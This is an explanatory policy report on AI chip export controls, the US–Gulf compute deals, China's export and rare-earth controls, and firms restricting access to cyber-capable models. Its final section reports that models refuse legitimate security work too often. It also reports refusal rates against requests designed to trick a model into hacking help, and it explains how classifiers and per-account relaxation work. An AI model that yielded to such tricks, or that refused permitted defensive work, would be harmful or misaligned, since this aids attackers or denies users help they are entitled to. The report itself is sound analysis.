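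Third countries had more to negotiate over in 2025 than under the November rule. The 2025 framework set out how they could get a larger quota, gave companies four months to comment before they had to comply, and required four US departments to annually review the quotas for later years. The November rule took effect on publication. A government that wants to get off the list of five can strengthen its export controls and help BIS with enforcement, but BIS's summary doesn't specify what standard it must meet. The summary lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. In 2025 the administration criticised the framework for downgrading friendly countries.

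BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies must get licences by 17 February or stop renting to them, which leaves BIS about four weeks to consider objections.

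## Access by agreement: the Gulf deals and American AI exports

The chip rules of 2025 and 2026 applied to other countries whether or not they agreed. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia also negotiated with the United States, offering investment, energy and somewhat looser ties to China in return for American chips. If control over compute can ever rest on consent, it should in these deals, because both governments wanted them and had something to bargain with.

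### Microsoft and G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) counts Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 as a milestone in the UAE's partnership with the United States. Microsoft took a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Both companies gave the US and UAE governments security assurances. G42 had already given up its work with China, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the *Wall Street Journal*.

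The Biden administration approved the deal. According to industry sources cited in a December 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, a commercial reason for the deal was that Microsoft and G42 would sell American technology in emerging markets before Chinese companies could establish themselves there. Switching cloud providers is expensive, so customers tend to stay with their first one.

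### What the Gulf states promised and what they received

The larger agreements date from President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, expects it to be the largest such facility outside the United States. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) puts the planned imports at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, 20% of the chips were to go to G42 and most of the rest to American companies.

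G42 is building the campus, but OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate its first big cluster, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. Using American operators gives the United States considerable control over machines on Emirati land.

In return, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI. That is about a quarter of the country's output each year, so the pledge is probably more of an ambition than a firm spending plan. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's deal consisted mainly of agreements between companies, which CNAS values at over $80 billion.

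The Commerce Department issued the first big licences for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, in November 2025. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the approval for the UAE depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint American and Emirati oversight.

| Buyer | Announced plan | Licensed | Known deliveries by November 2026 |
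|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | About 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Part of a first batch that reached the UAE in May 2026; size not public |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 600,000 chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | None announced; about 27,000 chips due in stages from late 2026 |

The quota that the Biden administration had planned for the whole of the UAE from 2025 to 2027 would have covered about 22,000 B200s. G42's licence alone covered over one and a half times as many chips, and the GB300 is newer and faster than the B200. Even so, the licence covered only a small part of the planned campus. Humain expects its 27,000 chips to need up to 84 megawatts. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 109 megawatts, roughly half of the campus's first 200-megawatt phase and about 2% of the full 5 gigawatts.

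The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, as saying more were on the way. Neither government appears to have published a running total. The country already had advanced hardware before the May shipment. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that its Emirati data centres held the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100s) and that it had licences for another 60,400.

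### The July 2026 exemption

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and let approved organisations there receive AI chips without licences. GDN Online lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI among them. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner, commitments to prevent diversion, and the country's support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* mentions an American export control officer stationed in the country.

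Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute objected that help in a war is a good reason to reward an ally but little evidence that the ally can protect a data centre, The Jerusalem Post reports in *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. The newspaper also quotes Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who suspected an illegal "pay-to-play scheme" because of financial ties between Tahnoon and Trump. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

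G42's exemption is temporary. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that certain Emirati companies will lose their approval unless they "become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027. G42 is evidently one of them, since the Jerusalem Post reports that it can buy freely for at least nine months and plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors. That would make it easier for the US government to give G42 orders, but a change of shareholders won't by itself improve the physical security of its server rooms.

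### An export programme and a coalition

The Trump administration has tried to turn such deals into a general policy. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program and required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages covering chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Each group must name its target countries, say who will build, own and operate the data centres, and comply with export controls. The government can support selected proposals with loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Foreign buyers may therefore get cheaper finance and a system that works on delivery. Their obligations depend on the contracts and licence conditions they accept, and the order doesn't guarantee them a supply of chips.

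The State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of governments, in December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were the first to sign its declaration with the United States. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. Signatories pledge to cooperate on supply chains from minerals to AI models, to reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement, so it gives signatories a place in joint projects and discussions but no enforceable right to buy anything.

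Signing on to the supply-chain coalition gave Singapore little protection from export controls. Eleven months later, BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion. The Megaspeed affair may justify the concern, but a coalition partner might have expected a chance to fix the problem first.

### Safety reasons and market reasons

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) makes the best-developed case for exporting by agreement. It wants the United States to keep the most powerful computing clusters at home or with its closest allies, and to supply other partners with somewhat less powerful systems. Those partners would get useful AI and help with security, and would have less reason to buy from China. CNAS worries that restrictions alone would alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers.

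CNAS argues partly on security grounds: an American-designed data centre with agreed safeguards is less likely to leak chips or computing power to China's army than one that Washington knows nothing about. CNAS also wants common standards for data-centre security and technical checks that don't expose a customer's private data. These measures could reduce theft and misuse whichever company makes the sale.

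Other reasons concern market share and influence. CNAS wants the United States to be the "AI partner of choice", to win over undecided countries and to crowd out Chinese technology. It also recommends offering partners useful applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing. That might limit the number of countries able to build dangerous models, but it would also keep partners dependent on American suppliers. Because CNAS treats American leadership as good for security in itself, its security and market reasons tend to overlap. A rough way to separate them is to imagine an equally secure data centre built by a French company with French chips, which would satisfy the security reasons but not the market ones.

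The strongest AI safety argument is against exporting large clusters. Supporters of what the Carnegie Endowment calls a "strategy of control" fear that these exports will bring more countries into an already dangerous race. They also fear that a host government could steal model weights or even seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. American operators reduce these risks, but they could do little to stop soldiers from taking over a site.

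War also endangers computing infrastructure in the Gulf. The National reports that the Emirati company Aleria reconsidered its plan to put its computing in a single centre after the conflict with Iran exposed weaknesses in the region's cloud infrastructure. BIS has dropped its general control on exporting closed model weights, so the protection of weights in Abu Dhabi depends largely on the companies and the terms of these agreements.

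### Could the UAE have refused?

The philosopher Seth Lazar describes a similar problem with online platforms, whose users supposedly accept a company's power by clicking "agree". In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he writes that "consent is morally effective only if you have a reasonable alternative to consenting". People can leave the digital world, but he doesn't consider this a reasonable alternative because it requires such a great personal sacrifice.

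When the UAE agreed to the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025, it had no supplier other than the United States for computing on the scale of the campus. ServerNews reports that Huawei tried to sell chips to the UAE, but the Carnegie Endowment had pointed out in 2024 that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. The UAE could not realistically make the chips itself.

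However, the UAE didn't need the campus the way most people need a phone. The campus is meant to serve customers across a region that holds nearly half the world's population, while the UAE has around 11 million people. If it had refused, it would have lost a large business opportunity but could have met its own basic needs with a much smaller data centre. By Lazar's standard, its consent to the campus looks reasonably free. Its consent to the limits on working with China is more doubtful, because those conditions came with the only large supply of advanced chips. Even so, the UAE had more bargaining power than most. It lobbied for years, approached the White House again once the war had begun, and got better terms.

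Another of Lazar's objections to consent is that people can't accept burdens on behalf of others. Tahnoon advises the UAE's president on national security and controls the company that gains most from the agreement. Residents who might prefer a different bargain can't vote him out. A Kenyan company that rents computing power from Abu Dhabi will also depend on conditions that neither it nor its government negotiated.

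Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) sets a stricter standard. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other could make. In Pettit's example, someone who walks through an open door still depends on the doorkeeper if the doorkeeper can shut it whenever he likes with little consequence for himself. Hamilton applies the idea to technology companies, but notes that other republican writers have extended it to relations between states.

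The United States can interfere. BIS can remove G42 from the approved list, and American operators could stop serving customers on the campus. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that Washington will also cut off allies' access to models at short notice.

It is less clear whether Washington could do this to the UAE with impunity. The Emiratis have almost no protection in US courts, but they could withhold investment or military cooperation, and American companies would lose money. This limits American power, though how much depends on how badly Washington needs the UAE at the time. A poorer country with no bases or investment funds to offer wouldn't have this leverage.

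The UAE also has to worry about politics it can't influence. Hancock reports that after the scandal at Nvidia, leading members of Congress pressed for new chip controls, and Gulf governments feared Washington would approve fewer exports. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the deals are safe because they rest on agreements between governments. He may be right, but Congress could still change the rules without the UAE's consent.

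Al Otaiba has said that the UAE is "not hedging" on American technology. He may mean it, but from outside, genuine enthusiasm can be hard to tell from the caution Hamilton describes in a spouse who overpraises a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst.

A supplier that can stop selling may still meet this standard. A customer with several suppliers isn't dominated by any of them, and even a monopolist can accept limits on its power. The United States could promise published grounds for withdrawal, a notice period and an independent hearing, while keeping the right to act at once against proven diversion. These promises would reduce security only slightly and would make the UAE's consent more meaningful.

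### How other countries try to depend less

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree and describe the choice with a simple model. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. A government chooses its openness to foreign AI, O, between 0 (none) and 1. Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, and exposes the country to risks that grow steadily. Solving their condition for the best choice gives

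O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the harm from exposure, and λ is how much the government minds risk. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 10 and λp = 1, the best level of openness is 0.4. If the harm from exposure doubles, the best level falls to 0.15. A supplier that cuts off one customer without warning raises p for all its other customers, so it can lose business even with countries it never threatened.

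National computing is the most expensive response. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3–5 billion, and of a 1-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. The chips would still come from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Even the UAE's "sovereign" systems run on Nvidia chips. These systems protect Emirati data from foreign cloud companies, but the UAE still needs Washington's approval to get the next generation of hardware.

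Countries can share the cost. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together, the gigafactories would have fewer chips than a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

Running open-weight models is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run such models for its own sensitive work for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt one to a national language for less than $10 million. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and would fit in the memory of 35 H100s, though serving users would require more chips. Almost any government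 could afford this hardware, and nobody can withdraw a copy of the model that a government already has.

Open models are less capable than the strongest closed ones, which is a drawback particularly for defence against cyberattacks. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded six or seven times. A country that relies on open models may therefore have weaker tools than its attackers. China could also stop releasing its best models, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the hardware to run them.

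### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe has faced a similar choice before, over satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europeans were American allies and could use GPS for free, yet they built their own system, Galileo. Russia revived its system and China built another, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that when one country controls something everyone depends on, even its allies build duplicates, because the controlling country's assurances are never fully credible.

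Pettit's doorkeeper example explains well why Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. Europe was responding to the United States' power to restrict GPS, even though the United States was then treating civilian users better than before. The comparison suggests that generous chip deals will slow the search for alternatives but not end it.

But frontier AI is much harder to duplicate. Galileo took well over a decade to start providing services but was still useful then, because working out a position on a map is the same task every year. A country that takes that long to match today's best AI model will have a badly outdated one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Europe could also launch Galileo without American permission, whereas its gigafactories will need new American chips every few years.

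## China's controls and its offer of global governance

China ranks second in AI, far behind the United States in compute but only months behind in models. It also refines most of the rare earths that chipmakers and arms makers need. Its government controls exports of those metals and limits what Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia. Since October 2026 it has also required companies to register before they transfer their best AI technology abroad. The government gives security reasons for much of this, as the US government does, while telling developing countries that it opposes technological monopolies.

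### Rare earths and chip materials

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, best known for their use in strong permanent magnets. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) restricts their export under the Export Control Law of 2020 and its regulations on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The ministry first restricted two other metals, gallium and germanium, in August 2023 and has since added several measures, usually soon after an American one. It has suspended the harshest of these until January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

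| Measure | Applies to | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | All countries | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (December 2024) | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | All countries | In force |
| Rules on foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | All countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

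The October 2025 rules went furthest. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes them as China's first practical use of a power to control foreign-made goods. They covered foreign goods that were made with Chinese rare-earth technology or in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. From December 2025, a Japanese factory would have needed a licence from Beijing to sell a magnet containing a little Chinese dysprosium to a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines.

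Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that this closely resembles the American rules on foreign-made goods. The American threshold for controlled content is usually much higher, at 25%, but it is zero for some chipmaking equipment.

These rules could have slowed chip production, because chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets in the motors that position silicon wafers. The main October announcement required case-by-case review of exports for AI research with potential military uses and for chips of 14 nanometres or less, a threshold close to the one BIS set in 2022. China supplied 99% of gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), but restricting it threatens AI less directly because it goes mainly into power electronics and radio parts, while AI processors are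 made of silicon.

China can cause shortages without banning exports. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes that the export licensing China introduced in April 2025 crippled international supply because the Ministry of Commerce was slow to process applications.

MOFCOM justified the October rules by the military uses of rare earths at a time of frequent wars. That danger is real, since rare-earth magnets go into weapons guidance systems. But a MOFCOM spokesman also presented the rules as a response to a new American rule that extended US restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, the United States agreed to delay its rule and China suspended its own. China's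 suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, the same day as the two countries' trade truce. The ban on sales to American military buyers has stayed in force, and it fits the stated danger much better than a licence requirement for any magnet with a trace of Chinese metal.

Other countries got less relief. While the October rules were suspended, MOFCOM restricted dual-use exports that might strengthen Japan's armed forces, and in February 2026 it put 40 Japanese organisations on its control and watch lists (Jiang and Xiong, 2026, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*). In April, it barred exports to seven European organisations, including the arms manufacturer FN Herstal, and forbade people outside China from passing Chinese dual-use goods to them (MOFCOM, 2026).

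China criticises US export controls that resemble its own. When Washington added Chinese companies to the Entity List on 8 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused it of overstretching national security and imposing "long-arm jurisdiction". China announced its own rules for foreign-made goods the next day, 9 October.

### Limits on buying Nvidia chips

In 2025 Beijing began to keep out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let the company sell. According to Techopedia's *China Bans Nvidia Chips* (2025), regulators issued guidance on the H20 in July. In September they told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) cites a report, based on accounts from ByteDance employees, that regulators had also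 barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 chip and summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. The fear has some basis, since American researchers have openly discussed chips that someone could switch off remotely.

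But Beijing's conduct suggests that it mainly wants to help Chinese chipmakers. Techopedia cites a *Financial Times* report that regulators acted after concluding that Chinese chips could match the Nvidia models on sale in China. In 2026 Beijing let several companies bring in some H200s but kept most of them in Hong Kong, although a backdoor would be just as dangerous in the chips it let in. Alibaba and ByteDance also train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where Beijing is less able to guard against American interference.

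China could have barred Nvidia chips from government and military systems without restricting online retailers. Its broader rule contributes to the chip shortage that Chinese developers complain about.

Beijing has begun to treat American models in a similar way. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that could let the United States monitor them. Anthropic does not officially serve China, so these users got access through foreign intermediaries, which the authorities had previously tolerated.

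### Permission to launch a chatbot

Since August 2023, China has required providers of AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a government security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the services to the Chinese public. Providers had filed 346 generative AI services by April 2025, according to *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026). The assessment deals mainly with content, including political content. It doesn't apply to research or internal tools, and it wasn't designed to stop companies from publishing their weights for foreigners to download.

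Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could extend this system to dangerous capabilities by adding tests for cyberattack and autonomy to the existing filing. He contrasts Beijing's published requirements with the improvised American restrictions of June 2026. Companies can plan better around published rules, but Beijing's also require them to censor political speech.

### The export draft of October 2026

In July 2026, three unnamed people told Reuters that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* adds that the limits might apply only to future models and that it was unclear whether they would take effect. MacCarthy made a stronger claim that month, writing that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

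The rules Beijing actually proposed were milder. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. In mid-November the rules were still a draft, and the only part in force was a duty to register before selling, licensing or otherwise transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad.

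Under the draft, the weights, source code and core design of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training with at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that no released Chinese model meets the first condition, since the one trained with the most compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, meet the second. Chinese developers often build models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so the models are large relative to the compute used to train them. The third condition is so vague that a weak but popular model could meet it.

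What a company may do with such a model depends on how it reaches foreign users. In a question-and-answer statement issued with the draft, MOFCOM distinguished these routes:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
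| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Publishing new weights | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Weights already public | No licence |

MOFCOM says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and it warns that "non-state actors" could attack critical infrastructure. The proposed ban on exporting AI that writes and mutates malicious code fits these concerns. Exempting online access also makes sense for safety, because the operator keeps control of the model.

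The draft's promise of automatic licences for publishing weights is harder to explain as a precaution against misuse, since publication is the one export route that nobody can reverse. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* notes that the draft also covers advanced chip design and computing clusters of 10,000 chips, which it says pose no misuse risk. It interprets the whole package as economic leverage justified on safety grounds.

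The registration duty supports that reading to some extent. It applies when a Chinese owner of listed technology comes under foreign control, even if no code crosses the border. In 2026, Beijing forced Meta to undo its deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk explains that the new rules would let MOFCOM stop such a sale through export control, wherever the company had moved. Stopping the sale would protect Chinese technology without making an AI agent any safer.

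### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's public position puts development first. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. He warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. The plan's principles include respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, and AI that is safe and controllable. It calls for more computing infrastructure in poorer countries, support for open-source communities, and a central role for the United Nations.

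Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed the agreement to create WAICO on 16 July 2026. More signed on 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. WAICO is outside the UN system, though, and has its headquarters in Shanghai.

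So far, China has offered more training than computing power. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. As long as China is short of chips itself, it can hardly match the exports that Washington has licensed for the Gulf.

MOFCOM's October statement made a more valuable offer by promising WAICO members easier access to controlled technology for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Non-members would presumably wait longer or do without. Washington's 2025 framework also gave some countries easier access than others, but based on security ties and trust. A government might join WAICO because it likes China's vision or because it wants to keep receiving Chinese models.

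American officials usually describe a danger and then ask for an exception to normal trade, whereas Chinese officials are more likely to present their controls as routine administration. MOFCOM described the October draft as regular maintenance of a catalogue it had revised since 2001, and said the draft was aimed at no particular country. But Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), called it "more than routine maintenance". MOFCOM's language would count as less securitising than Washington's in Buzan et al.'s sense, although the restrictions can be just as coercive.

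Respect for sovereignty would protect a small country from American conditions on how it uses AI, but it would also protect a government that uses AI to spy on its own citizens.

### Do open weights give power away?

Chinese officials cite open-source AI as proof that they reject monopoly. One said in June 2026 that China opposed "closed and exclusive development models", according to China Daily. This is largely true, because anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model without Beijing's permission. American companies benefit too. MacCarthy lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the users of Chinese models, and cites an estimate that these models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

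Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. ChinaTalk describes them as followers that gave up revenue to gain trust and customers worldwide. That motive could weaken once they catch up with American companies or need to recover the cost of larger models.

The October draft also gives the government a way to stop open releases. Colville expects the releases to continue because they are part of the leadership's AI strategy, but he thinks the ministries could use licences to delay or block them. Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*.

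Foreigners can keep using the copies they have already downloaded, but these soon become dated. A model that trails the American frontier by seven months on release will trail it by about 19 months a year later if no successor appears. Open weights therefore spread power for as long as China keeps publishing new ones. Existing copies will keep some of their value if it stops, but a country that relies on getting a better model every year still depends on Beijing.

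The first signs after the draft were reassuring. Four days later, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly by 22 October, though the news came from a social media account affiliated with state television.

### How Beijing decides

The published rules show fairly clearly what companies must do, but much less evidence shows why officials chose them. Accounts of the July meetings come from anonymous sources, and neither MOFCOM nor the state planning agency answered Reuters' questions. Two of those sources said officials feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos model against China. That would be a genuine security motive, but people outside the government cannot tell how much it mattered compared with protecting Chinese companies.

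It is also unclear why the October draft was milder than the July reports had suggested. MOFCOM says it consulted major companies beforehand, so they may have persuaded it to drop stricter limits. Alternatively, officials may have discussed stricter limits they never intended to adopt, or may be keeping them for later.

The draft's procedure compares well with that of the American remote-access rule of November 2026, which took effect on publication. Beijing allowed a month for comments before finalising its licence requirements, although it imposed registration at once. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they become outdated. That would lift controls on old models but keep them on the newest ones indefinitely, and MOFCOM hasn't said what reduction in danger would justify lifting those controls.

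Much will depend on how "automatic" licensing works in practice. MOFCOM describes a process in which companies report an export and can go ahead almost immediately. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. A developer could tolerate a wait of that length, but MOFCOM's slow licensing of rare-earth exports in 2025 showed how much damage longer delays can do.

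## Firms that restrict their own models: Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company can restrict access to its own AI models without government help. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers but limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Both companies said they wanted to keep these abilities from attackers while defenders repaired their systems.

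### How a company controls access

A company can control its model much more precisely than BIS can control a chip, as long as the model's weights stay on servers the company trusts. It can turn a customer away, block some of their requests, or close their account later. To block requests, companies train the model to refuse them and add classifiers, which are separate programs that check for signs of misuse. Companies can relax these safeguards for particular accounts, so two customers may get very different help from the same model.

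Customers who want fewer safeguards have to apply. An applicant to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* may have to describe its organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it plans. Approved customers should use this access only for their own security work, not to run products for other people.

### Who got Mythos Preview

*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven outside organisations that joined Anthropic's programme at its launch on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws and to test their defences. Everyone else was limited to weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

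Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Once these ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access.

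Choosing members by how many people depend on them makes sense, because one fix to a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether it applied the criterion evenly. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

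Anthropic has since widened access in stages. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public that redirects risky security and biology questions to a weaker model. Glasswing members got the less restricted Mythos 5. Days later, the US government's order took both models offline. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, as it describes in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model their own instructions. Since October, security professionals on paid plans have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

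The August product is less restrictive than a closed list of members. It gives a company most of what it needs to fix its own software, but makes it much harder to ask for an attack on someone else's. Anthropic took more than four months to offer it. That may have been reasonable for a new kind of safeguard, but it left most defenders without help in the meantime.

### What OpenAI kept back in Astra

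OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that grade. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

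OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Access for paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers was to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced security work was limited at first to a few "alpha testers", and then to approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue.

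Vetting matters because refusals are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the classifiers to catch. OpenAI also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work that has little to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had already met high refusal rates from leading models.

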